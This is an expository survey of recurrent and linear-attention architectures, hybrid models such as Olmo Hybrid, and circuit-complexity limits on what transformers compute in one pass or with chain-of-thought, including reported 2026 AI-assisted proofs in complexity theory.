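In linear attention every token adds to the state and nothing ever leaves it. Suppose a program sets a variable to 2 and later to 7, and a layer stores both values under the key (1, 0). A query for that key then returns the average, 4.5. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) looked at $S_t$ as the weights of a small second network that the main network rewrites as it reads. Schmidhuber had studied such "fast weights" in the early 1990s. Seen this way, the obvious remedy is to correct the weights as well as add to them. For keys of length one, their rule is

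$$S_t=(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_tv_t^{\top},$$

where $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At $\beta_t=1$ the first term erases whatever the state held under the key $k_t$ and the second writes the new value, so the query returns 7. A network with this rule is a DeltaNet.

Another line of work let old entries fade. State-space models come from control engineering, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, give their basic form as

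$$x_i=Ax_{i-1}+Bu_i,\qquad y_i=Cx_i+Du_i,$$

with input $u_i$, state $x_i$ and output $y_i$. Early versions applied the same matrices to every token. Later ones, such as Mamba, let the update depend on the token. Dao and Gu (2024) showed that one family of these models is a form of attention, a result they named state-space duality. If each step multiplies the old state by a number $a_t$ and then adds $k_tv_t^{\top}$, writing out all the steps gives

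$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\big(a_ta_{t-1}\cdots a_{j+1}\big)\,(q_t\cdot k_j)\,v_j.$$

This is attention without the softmax, in which a token's weight shrinks with each later step. In the three-token example, with every $a_t$ equal to one half, the recurrent and attention forms both give 3.5 for the query (0, 1). The recurrent form needs less arithmetic on long texts, but the attention form suits graphics processors, so software can use whichever is faster for a given stretch of text.

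### Turning a trained transformer into a recurrent network

The 2020 equivalence does not cover softmax, so engineers have to retrain an existing transformer to turn it into a recurrent network. *Linearizing Large Language Models* (2024) introduced SUPRA, a method that replaces the exponential with a learned feature map, $\phi(x)=\max(0,Wx+b)$, adds a fading factor, and replaces the division by $z_t$ with a more stable way of rescaling the output. SUPRA then trains the altered network further, using around 5% of the compute usually needed to train a model from scratch.

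After 100 billion tokens of this training, a converted Mistral-7B scored 77.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, compared with 81.0% for the original. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, its score fell from 62.4% to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Poorer training data may explain part of the drop. But a Mamba model of the same size, trained from scratch on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 33.3% on MMLU, so the weakness is not limited to converted models.

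The models showed a similar gap on long documents. On questions about research papers, the original Mistral's score rose from 21.5 to 33.6 when it was given 8,192 tokens of the paper instead of 2,048, while the converted model's score fell from 19.4 to 17.1. One cause is the fading factor, which leaves a token with at most 0.03% of its original weight after 2,048 steps.

The converted model seems to keep much of what Mistral had learned about language but to look things up in a different way, rather than computing softmax attention more efficiently. In smaller trials, the researchers first trained only the new features, so that they could approximate softmax, and then trained the whole network. This worked no better than training everything at once.

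### What a fixed-size state loses

The three-token example ended with the state (3, 6). If the values had been 3, 6 and 0 instead of 2, 5 and 1, the state and the normaliser would have been the same, so any later query would get the same result from both histories. A larger state only delays the problem, because a state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ texts, and copying a text requires distinguishing it from every other text of that length. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Jelassi and colleagues (2024) for this limit on copying. A transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text.

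State-space models also have trouble with recall in small tests. Fu and colleagues gave two-layer models sequences such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the right continuation is 2 because 2 followed the first "a". Attention scored 100%, and two state-space models of the time scored 86% and 78%. When the task was to repeat whatever had followed a special marker, attention again scored 100%, and the same two models scored 36% and 7%.

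The counting argument cannot explain failures on sequences this short. Merrill and colleagues trained a purely recurrent model to look up one entry in a list of 128 zeros and ones. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Any language model's state can hold far more than 128 bits. A single recurrent layer of their 7-billion-parameter model stores about 550,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits, enough in principle for half a million tokens.

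Interference between keys is a more likely cause. In the example, the query (0, 1) should retrieve 5 but retrieves 3, because the third key overlaps with the second. Keys of 96 numbers, the size Merrill and colleagues use, allow at most 96 directions that don't overlap. A layer that stores more than 96 items must use some keys that partly overlap, long before it runs out of bits. But at 32,768 tokens, that recurrent layer takes up only about one megabyte, compared with 512 for a full attention layer.

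### Following a sequence of changes

*The Illusion of State* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that many linear recurrent networks track a changing situation no better than transformers do, although recurrence should suit them to the task. S4 and Mamba, two well-known state-space models, can solve only problems in TC0, a class of highly parallel problems that also contains everything a transformer can do in one pass. If a standard conjecture holds, neither model can follow the order of five objects through arbitrarily many swaps.

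The reason is how the updates combine. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, write a linear recurrent layer as $S_{t+1}=A_tS_t+b_t$, so an early token's effect depends on the product of all the matrices $A_t$ that come after it. In linear attention each $A_t$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and in Mamba it only shrinks each entry by some factor, so the order of the matrices doesn't affect their product. Order does matter for swaps. If a ball is under the first of three cups, swapping cups one and two and then cups two and three moves it to third place, while the same swaps in reverse order move it to second.

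So the matrices must depend on the token and must also be able to mix entries. DeltaNet's matrices do both, but in the original version they have the wrong strength. With $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$,

$$I-kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix turns a state of (2, 5) into (3.5, 3.5), erasing the order of the entries. The second turns it into (5, 2), swapping them. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) therefore doubled the correction. This gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, since the matrix then turns $(1,-1)$ into $(-1,1)$.

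| Update to the old state | What one step can do | Long sequences of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention: keep it | Add | No |
| S4, Mamba: shrink its entries | Add and fade | No |
| DeltaNet: multiply by $I-\beta kk^{\top}$ | Erase under one key | Failed in tests; not settled in theory |
| DeltaNet with $I-2\beta kk^{\top}$ | Erase or swap | Yes |

Merrill and colleagues tested this with short programs that keep reassigning five variables. A recurrent model with the doubled correction was almost perfect at every length they tried. Without the doubling, it scored 22% after 128 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A transformer's accuracy also fell quickly.

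Even DeltaNet, the improved version, is less serial than a classical recurrent network. Its updates are linear, so hardware can multiply two of them into one. It can merge a thousand updates in pairs, then keep merging the results in pairs, and finish in about ten rounds. A classical network applies a nonlinear function at every step, which prevents this merging and makes training slow. DeltaNet therefore gains some ability to track order while remaining almost as parallel as a transformer.

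### Hybrid models

Since attention is good at recall and a suitable recurrent layer is good at tracking, many recent models use both. In 2022, Fu and colleagues found that a small state-space model with just two attention layers predicted web text better than a transformer of the same size. Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H are larger examples. They differ from other models in training data as well as design, so it is hard to know what combining the two kinds of layer contributes.

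Merrill and colleagues made a closer comparison by replacing three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a version of DeltaNet that has both fading and the doubled correction. They trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU after training on 49% fewer tokens. On a test of finding information in 64,000-token contexts, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9%, compared with 70.9% for Olmo 3. Its score rose to 85.0% when the researchers also removed its rotary position signals.

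They also proved that a hybrid can do a task that neither of its components can do alone. In this task, a program repeatedly swaps a set of pointers, then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. The proof that a transformer cannot do it rests on an unproven conjecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a bound for a similar hybrid without relying on such a conjecture. The bound is in terms of how much intermediate text a model has to write.

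Merrill and colleagues' measurements count against the idea that Olmo Hybrid learns faster because it can track state, though they offer a theory along those lines. They trained hybrids of about a billion parameters with and without the doubled correction, which swap tracking depended on, and the two predicted text about equally well (0.669 and 0.667 bits per byte, where lower is better). Mamba layers did worse than DeltaNet layers, as the theory predicts, but those designs also differ in other ways.

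The advantage was also less consistent after the later stages of training. Olmo Hybrid kept its lead on factual knowledge but fell behind on long mathematical reasoning. After training on preferred answers, it solved 10% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, while Olmo 3 solved 24%. The researchers had reused training data built for Olmo 3 and suspect that this accounts for some of the gap.

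Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply under software settings that an ordinary transformer tolerates. Storing the recurrent state in 32-bit numbers largely restored them, which suggests that small rounding errors had been building up as each token rewrote the state.

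## What can a fixed number of layers not compute in a single pass?

In a single pass, S4, Mamba and the transformer can solve only problems in TC0, a class from circuit complexity. That field studies how large and how deep a network of simple logic gates must be to solve a problem. A transformer's layers resemble the levels of such a network, so theorists can turn limits on circuits into limits on transformers.

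### Circuits and their classes

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and the last gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes on unlimited parallel hardware. For example,

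$$(a\wedge b)\vee(a\wedge c)\vee(b\wedge c)$$

outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. It has four gates and a depth of 2.

Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem such as "are most of these bits 1?" needs a separate circuit for every input length $n$. Complexity classes describe how size and depth grow with $n$. The circuit classes below all require polynomial size, meaning at most about $n^k$ gates for some fixed $k$, and a simple rule that generates the circuit for each length.

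| Class | Definition | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two $n$-bit numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether most of $n$ bits are 1 |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to $\log n$, with at most two inputs per gate | Evaluating a nested formula of ANDs and ORs |
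| L | A computer whose working memory is proportional to $\log n$ bits | Deciding whether a network of two-way roads joins two towns |
| P | A computer whose running time is polynomial in $n$ | Evaluating any given circuit |

A constant-depth circuit can add two binary numbers, even though addition looks serial when we carry digits by hand. A carry enters a column if some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one. The circuit can check all these pairs of columns at once and combine the results with OR gates.

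Majority is harder. Extending the three-input circuit above to 101 inputs would take about $2\times10^{29}$ AND gates, one for every set of 51 inputs. Cleverer circuits need fewer gates, but Ajtai (1983) and Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) proved that no circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute majority with AND, OR and NOT alone. The same is true of parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd.

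Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, write the first two inclusions as AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 contains problems outside AC0, but they don't know whether TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 = P remains possible.

### From a forward pass to a circuit

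Suppose a transformer's weights stay fixed as the input length $n$ grows, and every number inside it has $2\log_2 n$ bits, which is 20 bits for 1,024 tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the usual proof that constant-depth circuits can simulate such a model. The proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer, then connects the circuits in order.

Most of the operations combine two numbers. Multiplying two 20-bit numbers is a function of 40 bits, so a table of all the results has $2^{40}$ rows, which is $n^4$. A circuit can implement this table directly. For each bit of the result, it has one AND gate for every row in which that bit is 1, and an OR gate that combines them. The circuit would be impractical to build, but its size is polynomial in $n$ and its depth does not depend on $n$. Division and the exponential in the softmax work the same way.

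Computing a query, key or value takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions, since the vectors have a fixed length. So does computing the score for one pair of positions, and the circuit can compute all $n^2$ scores in parallel. The feed-forward sublayer also does a fixed amount of work at each position.

The weighted average is different because it adds up $n$ terms. A table for the whole sum would have exponentially many rows, and adding the terms in pairs would take $\log_2 n$ rounds. Majority gates avoid both problems because, with some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of $n$ bits are 1. For example, a gate can test for at least two 1s among five bits by taking two extra inputs fixed at 1 and checking whether at least four of the seven inputs are 1. Running this test for every $k$ in parallel gives the exact count. Adding longer numbers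 takes more such steps, but the number of steps is still fixed.

Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. If that depth were 50, a 32-layer transformer would become a circuit of depth 1,600, whether it read ten tokens or ten million. That puts a single pass in TC0. Yuan and colleagues report that it stays in TC0 even when the model uses rotary position signals.

Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size would need more than AND, OR and NOT gates to simulate a transformer, because a layer that averages can compute majority. If a head gives every position the same weight and each position's value is its input bit, the average is above one half exactly when most of the bits are 1. A head that reads only one position cannot average in this way. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof by Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) that a transformer with only such heads stays within AC0, the class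 of problems that circuits of this depth and size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates alone.

### How numerical precision changes the class

If the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows, adding more terms eventually stops changing a sum. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues give an example in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (2026), using a number format that keeps three significant bits. It can store 8 and 10 but not 9, so 8 + 1 rounds back to 8. A running total of ones therefore climbs to 8 and stays there, however many more are added. For every fixed format, if the computer adds the terms in increasing order, there is some number $k$ such that copies of the same value beyond the $k$-th leave the sum unchanged.

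A circuit can count up to a fixed limit without majority gates. To check for at least eight 1s among $n$ inputs, it can use an AND gate for each set of eight inputs, roughly $n^8/40{,}320$ gates in all, and connect their outputs to an OR gate. This is why a transformer with constant precision can solve only problems in AC0, while one with logarithmic precision can also solve some TC0 problems outside AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a converse by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024). If the vectors can get longer as the input gets longer, transformers with constant precision can solve everything in AC0, and those with logarithmic precision can solve everything in TC0.

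Real models have fixed precision, but they also have a maximum context length, and numbering a million positions takes only 20 bits. In 32-bit floating point, a running total of ones stops increasing at $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, which is longer than most models' maximum context. Logarithmic precision therefore describes a model that keeps its running totals in 32 bits better than fixed precision does. In a common 16-bit format, the total would stop increasing at 2,048.

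### Five objects and a list of shuffles

The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called $S_5$. The word problem for $S_5$ is to compute the combined effect $g_1g_2\cdots g_n$ of a list of these rearrangements. The problem is just as hard when the list contains only swaps of two objects, since any rearrangement can be made with at most four swaps.

NC1 circuits can solve this by repeatedly merging the shuffles in pairs, just as hardware can merge DeltaNet's updates. Each merge needs only a table with 120 × 120 rows, and the number of rounds is proportional to $\log n$, so the circuit's total depth is too.

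Barrington (1989) proved that the problem is also complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in NC1 is a version of it in disguise. His construction represents a bit by a shuffle. For 0 the shuffle leaves everything in place, and for 1 it moves all five objects round a cycle. Let $\sigma$ be the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 and $\tau$ the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. To compute the AND of two bits, represent the first with $\sigma$ and the second with $\tau$, then do both and undo both in the same order:

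$$\sigma\,\tau\,\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}.$$

If either bit is 0, its shuffles do nothing and the other bit's shuffles cancel out. If both are 1, the result is another cycle through all five places, 1→3→2→5→4→1. One extra shuffle flips a bit, and AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit. Nesting this construction turns a circuit of depth $d$ into a list of at most $4^d$ shuffles, which is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ is proportional to $\log n$.

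This requires at least five objects. With four or fewer, nested combinations of this kind eventually cancel out, and TC0 circuits can compute the final order. Tracking the order of three cups in a shell game is therefore easier, in this sense, than tracking the order of five.

Suppose some transformer solved the five-object problem in one pass at every length. The simulation above would turn it into TC0 circuits. Barrington's construction turns any NC1 problem into a list of shuffles, and this adds almost no depth because each entry in the list depends on a single input bit. Together, they would give TC0 circuits for every problem in NC1, so the two classes would be equal. If the classes are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no such transformer exists. This argument does not apply to a model that writes down the order after every shuffle, because it uses many passes.

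This still leaves room for a transformer that fails only on a few unusual lists. Random shuffles largely close that gap. Take any list $g_1,g_2,g_3$, draw random shuffles $r_1,r_2,r_3$, and replace the list with

$$g_1r_1,\qquad r_1^{-1}g_2r_2,\qquad r_2^{-1}g_3r_3.$$

The new list is completely random, but undoing $r_3$ at the end gives the original list's answer. A method that works on most random lists can therefore solve any particular list by trying several randomized versions of it. *Ceiling of a Task* uses a stronger result by Miles and Viola (2013) for the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps. On long random lists of these, constant-depth circuits do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This result also has to assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, because proving it without that assumption would prove that they differ.

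### Proofs and conjectures

| Task, at every input length | Bits per number | Status of the claim that one pass cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority and parity | Constant | Proved |
| Tracking five objects | Constant | Proved |
| Deciding who can win from a given position in the board game Hex | Logarithmic | Proved |
| Tracking five objects | Logarithmic | True if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding out whether a route exists through one-way streets | Logarithmic | True if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

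The second row follows from the first. If every entry in a list either swaps the same two objects or does nothing, the final order shows whether the number of swaps was odd, which is the parity problem.

Determining which player can win from a Hex position, on boards of any size, is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. TC0 lies inside L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and a theorem from the 1960s shows that polynomial memory can solve problems that logarithmic memory cannot. So no transformer with logarithmic precision can determine the winner from every Hex position in one pass. This limit is proven but has little practical importance, since probably no practical algorithm can solve Hex on large boards either.

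The one-way-street problem is directed graph connectivity. It matters because a chain of deductions has the same form. If A implies B and B implies C, checking whether A implies C means looking for a route from A to C. The problem is complete for NL, the class of problems that a computer with logarithmic memory can solve if it is allowed to guess its next step. NL lies between L and P. If a single pass could solve the problem at every size, TC0, NC1, L and NL would all be equal. Allender and colleagues showed in a 2009 paper, cited in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), that even finding a way through a maze is hard for NC1.

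*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit on multi-layer models that holds at logarithmic precision and does not rely on an unproven conjecture. The task is a series of lookups in which each answer determines where to look next, as in "the birthplace of the teacher of the author of this book". A transformer with $L$ layers can do $L$ such lookups only if its width grows as a power of the input length. Width is the number of heads times the length of the vectors times the bits per number. Adding one layer reduces the required width exponentially.

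Their proof models a forward pass as groups of positions exchanging messages of limited size, one round per layer, and shows that the messages cannot carry enough information. It depends on the causal mask, which keeps later tokens from affecting the messages sent by earlier positions. A similar bound is much harder to prove for transformers without the mask, where all positions can attend to one another. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that such a bound would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, where the usual methods of proof fail.

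This bound is the best evidence that the limits of fixed depth are real and not an artifact of mistaken conjectures. It doesn't constrain today's models much, though, because the exponent on $n$ shrinks quickly with depth. For a model with dozens of layers, the width it requires is far below what engineers already use.

### TC0 and NC1 in December 2026

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to remain an open question, although AI systems settled many others in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed the question as open on 10 August. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results that OpenAI released in early October, includes 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none has a title that suggests an answer. Later that month, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson,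 2026) still treated TC0 ≠ NC1 as a conjecture. The absence of a result is only weak evidence about the answer, since OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about algebraic circuits, which compute with addition and multiplication. They showed that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that logic circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. OpenAI proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication later that week, but it also covers only arithmetic circuits, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections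 on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes.

Separating TC0 from NC1 would mean ruling out every possible circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. Fortnow describes a similar difficulty in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he says that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that "every possible set of weights" in a neural network fails on certain problems. The known bounds on TC0 are a long way from this. According to *TC0 wires*, a circuit of depth $d$ that computes parity needs about

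$$n^{1+2.41^{-d}}$$

wires, or connections between gates. At depth 4 that is roughly $n^{1.03}$, whereas a separation needs a bound that exceeds every polynomial.

Surprisingly, a slightly better bound of the same kind would be enough to prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. Chen and Tell (2019) showed that the formula only has to hold for some NC1-complete problem with every constant above 1 in place of 2.41. But Razborov and Rudich had shown in the 1990s that many of the known methods for proving such bounds would also tell certain scrambled functions from random ones. TC0 circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe nobody can tell from random, so a proof probably has to avoid this obstacle by working differently. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, suggests that the VP ≠ VNP proofs avoid it by using diagonalization, an old method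 that constructs a problem on which every candidate solution fails, taking the candidates in turn.

Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. The belief that TC0 and NC1 differ doesn't rest on either result, so a small adjustment seems reasonable there too. If TC0 and NC1 are equal, the limit on tracking five objects would not apply to transformers with logarithmic precision whose vectors can grow with the input.

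### Bounded inputs and many layers

Apart from Chen, Peng and Wu's bound, which also ties depth to width, these limits concern inputs that grow without end while the network stays the same. Real models read inputs of bounded length. For any single length, constant depth is always enough if the circuit may contain a table of all the answers. That is no help in practice, since a table for 128 shuffles would have about $10^{266}$ rows, but merging in pairs needs far less. Twenty rounds are enough for a million shuffles, and GPT-3's 96 layers would allow almost five layers per round. (Layer counts for the newest models are hard to come by. A commenter on Computational Complexity (2025) pointed out that the big laboratories have stopped publishing them.)

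Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved a general version of this in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They studied transformers that repeat the same block of layers more often as the input length $n$ grows, so that depth increases as $\log n$ without adding weights. Such a model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. Tracking five objects is one example, with a state for each of their 120 possible orders. The model can also decide graph connectivity, by finding which points are within two steps of each other, then four, then eight. Ten rounds cover a graph of 1,000 points. When they trained transformers on patterns that automata can recognise, the depth the models needed grew with input length much as the theory predicted.

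Merging works because any sequence of shuffles, however long, can be summarized as one of 120 rearrangements. A program with 1,000 bits of memory can be in any of $2^{1000}$ states, and the effect of a thousand of its steps may have no summary shorter than the steps themselves. Nobody knows how to evaluate an arbitrary circuit in logarithmic depth, for example, and most theorists doubt that it is possible. The limits of a single pass are therefore more likely to matter for long computations with a large, changing state than for tracking a few objects.

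In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts, which are solutions with far fewer layers than the input has steps. For example, we can tell whether a light switch has changed position by checking whether the total number of flips is odd, without following each flip in turn. They proved that every automaton has a shortcut of logarithmic depth, and that many have one of constant depth. They also trained small transformers on a range of automata and found that standard training can produce shortcuts. These were accurate on sequences like those in training but often failed on longer sequences or ones with a different mix of symbols.

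*Ceiling of a Task* reports a similar pattern for shuffles. Small transformers, mostly with four layers, learned to give the final order in one pass for short lists of shuffles, but accuracy collapsed as the lists grew towards 128. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists. Depth can therefore limit a real model at quite ordinary lengths, even though the theorem concerns unbounded ones.

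A transformer won't necessarily learn a task just because the task is in TC0. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers and found that predictions of failure were much more reliable than predictions of success. Parity is in TC0, yet their small transformers failed to fit even the training examples. Some theories had predicted failure on the grounds that transformers cannot express parity, but failure on the training data points to a problem with training instead. Theories in which each head reads only one position predict that majority is hard, but the trained models learned it and succeeded on inputs longer than any they had trained on. Large pretrained language models behaved differently from small models trained on a single task, so their abilities cannot be inferred from the architecture alone.

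## What does writing out intermediate steps add?

In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot follow five objects through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. The task becomes easy if the model writes down the order after every swap. Suppose the objects start as ABCDE and the prompt lists five swaps:

| Next swap | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| Places 1 and 2 | BACDE |
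| Places 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| Places 1 and 3 | CEBDA |
| Places 4 and 5 | CEBAD |
| Places 2 and 3 | CBEAD |

To write the fourth order, the model needs only the fourth swap and the third order, CEBDA, which already reflects the earlier swaps. If each of the 120 possible orders has its own token, a pass has to find those two items and look up the result in a table. There are ten possible swaps, so the table has 1,200 rows. The millionth swap needs no more layers than the first, and $n$ swaps take $n$ tokens.

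The same method works for every finite automaton. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can run any finite automaton on an input of $n$ tokens by writing the automaton's $n$ successive states, then one more token that indicates whether it accepts the input.

### Finding the right entry

Finding the next swap is harder than using the table. After writing three orders, the model has to find the fourth swap in the prompt, which means matching the number of orders written to a position in a list. This is awkward for attention because it computes averages, not counts. A count of 3 comes out as 3/10 if the head averages over ten positions and as 3/50 if it averages over fifty, and the model has to treat both fractions as the same count.

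Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. Suppose a position has computed $x/i$ and $1/i$ but not $x$ itself. It forms the vector $(x/i,\,1/i,\,-x/i,\,-1/i)$ and applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the average and rescales the vector to a fixed length. The negated entries keep the average at zero, so only the rescaling has any effect. If we plot $(x/i, 1/i)$ as a point on a plane, changing $i$ moves the point along a straight line through the origin. Rescaling keeps only the direction of that line, which depends on $x$ alone:

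$$\phi(x)=\frac{(x,\;1,\;-x,\;-1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}.$$

Both 3/10 and 3/50 therefore turn into $\phi(3)$. The dot product of two such vectors is

$$\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)=\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 when $q=k$ and is smaller otherwise. A query for 3 scores 1 against the key for 3, about 0.990 against the key for 2 and 0.997 against the key for 4. A head that puts all its weight on the highest score will read the right entry.

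### Simulating a Turing machine

A finite automaton's only memory is its current state. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, also has an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step, its head reads the symbol in one cell. A fixed table of rules maps that symbol and the current state to a symbol to write in the cell, a direction to move and a next state. The machine is slow, but with enough time it can run any algorithm.

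Writing out the whole tape after every step, as in the swap example, would take a thousand tokens per step for a thousand cells. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token per step, which records only the change: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Each pass then has to work out from these records what the current cell contains. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and the model has written four tokens:

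| Step | Symbol written | Move | Cell (not in the token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Right | 0 |
| 2 | b | Left | 1 |
| 3 | c | Right | 0 |
| 4 | d | Left | 1 |
| 5 | ? | ? | 0 |

For step 5, attention first adds up the moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1, which puts the tape head back at cell 0. (Attention actually computes an average, but the hash cancels the effect of the denominator.) Another attention head then searches for earlier steps at cell 0. Steps 1 and 3 match equally well, but the symbol from step 1 has been overwritten, so the later step has to win. The construction therefore gives every key a small penalty that shrinks for later steps and is never large enough to make a wrong cell win. The attention head reads "c" from step 3. The feedforward sublayer, whose weights contain the table of rules, combines "c" with the current state and produces the token for step 5.

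If the machine has never visited the cell, no key matches exactly. The head then retrieves a hash that differs from the query's, and the feedforward sublayer treats the cell as blank. The transformer uses a similar lookup to read the input, which is on a separate tape.

Always reading the latest entry in effect gives the transformer a memory that it can overwrite, even though the text itself only grows.

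### How tokens compare with time and memory

Let TIME($t$) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t$ steps, and SPACE($s$) those it can solve with about $s$ cells of tape. CoT($t$) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve if it writes about $t$ tokens before answering. "About" means up to a constant factor, and $t$ can grow with the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

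$$\mathrm{TIME}(t)\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{CoT}(t)\;\subseteq\;\mathrm{SPACE}(t+\log n),\qquad \mathrm{CoT}(t)\;\subseteq\;\widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2+n^2),$$

where the tilde allows for extra factors of $\log n$.

The lower bound, TIME($t$) ⊆ CoT($t$), follows from the simulation above, which uses one token for each step. The upper bounds come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. The transformer makes $n+t$ passes, and each pass reads the keys and values of at most $n+t$ positions, so there are at most $(n+t)^2$ comparisons between a query and a key. Each comparison uses arithmetic on numbers with about $\log n$ bits, which adds only logarithmic factors.

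The machine can save memory by not keeping a key-value cache. A single pass is in TC0 and therefore in L, so the machine can recompute it from the text with only logarithmic working memory, though very slowly. After each pass, it adds the new token to the text and erases its intermediate results. It needs to store at most the $t$ tokens written and a logarithmic amount of scratch space.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

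| Tokens written | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ | None outside TC0 |
| About $n$ | All that a Turing machine solves in linear time, but none that need more than linear memory or roughly quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly those in P |

The bounds above only place a model that writes about $\log n$ tokens within L, but *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that it stays within TC0, at least for fixed-point numbers of logarithmic length. The proof uses a circuit that tries every possible chain at once. With two possible tokens and ten steps, there are 1,024 chains. For each one, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer at its end. The checks run in parallel,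 so the depth stays constant. With $\log_2 n$ steps there are $2^{\log_2 n} = n$ chains, so the size stays polynomial. The argument fails for a chain of $n$ tokens because the circuit would have to check $2^n$ candidates, and its size would no longer be polynomial.

The swap problem shows why so few tokens don't help. If the model writes only $\log n$ orders for $n$ swaps, some pass has to combine at least $n/\log n$ swaps by itself, which is almost the original problem.

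A linear chain is enough for the swap problem and every other automaton. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer for a different kind of problem, computing the Strahler number of a tree, which measures how much the tree branches. A leaf has the number 0. Any other node takes the highest number among its children, plus one if at least two children share it. As trees, the expression $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ has the number 2 and $((a+b)+c)+d$ has 1. The number determines how many registers a computer needs to evaluate the expression. The model goes down and back up every branch, which takes $2n-1$ steps for a tree with $n$ nodes, or 13 for either expression. For binary trees written as formulas, the problem is NC1-complete, like tracking five objects, so a single pass probably cannot solve it at every size.

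Linear chains have limits too. Context-free languages have the kind of nested structure found in programming languages. Merrill and Sabharwal's time bound implies that transformers with linear chains can't recognise all of these languages unless some algorithm can parse them all in roughly quadratic time. The fastest known method takes as long as multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices.

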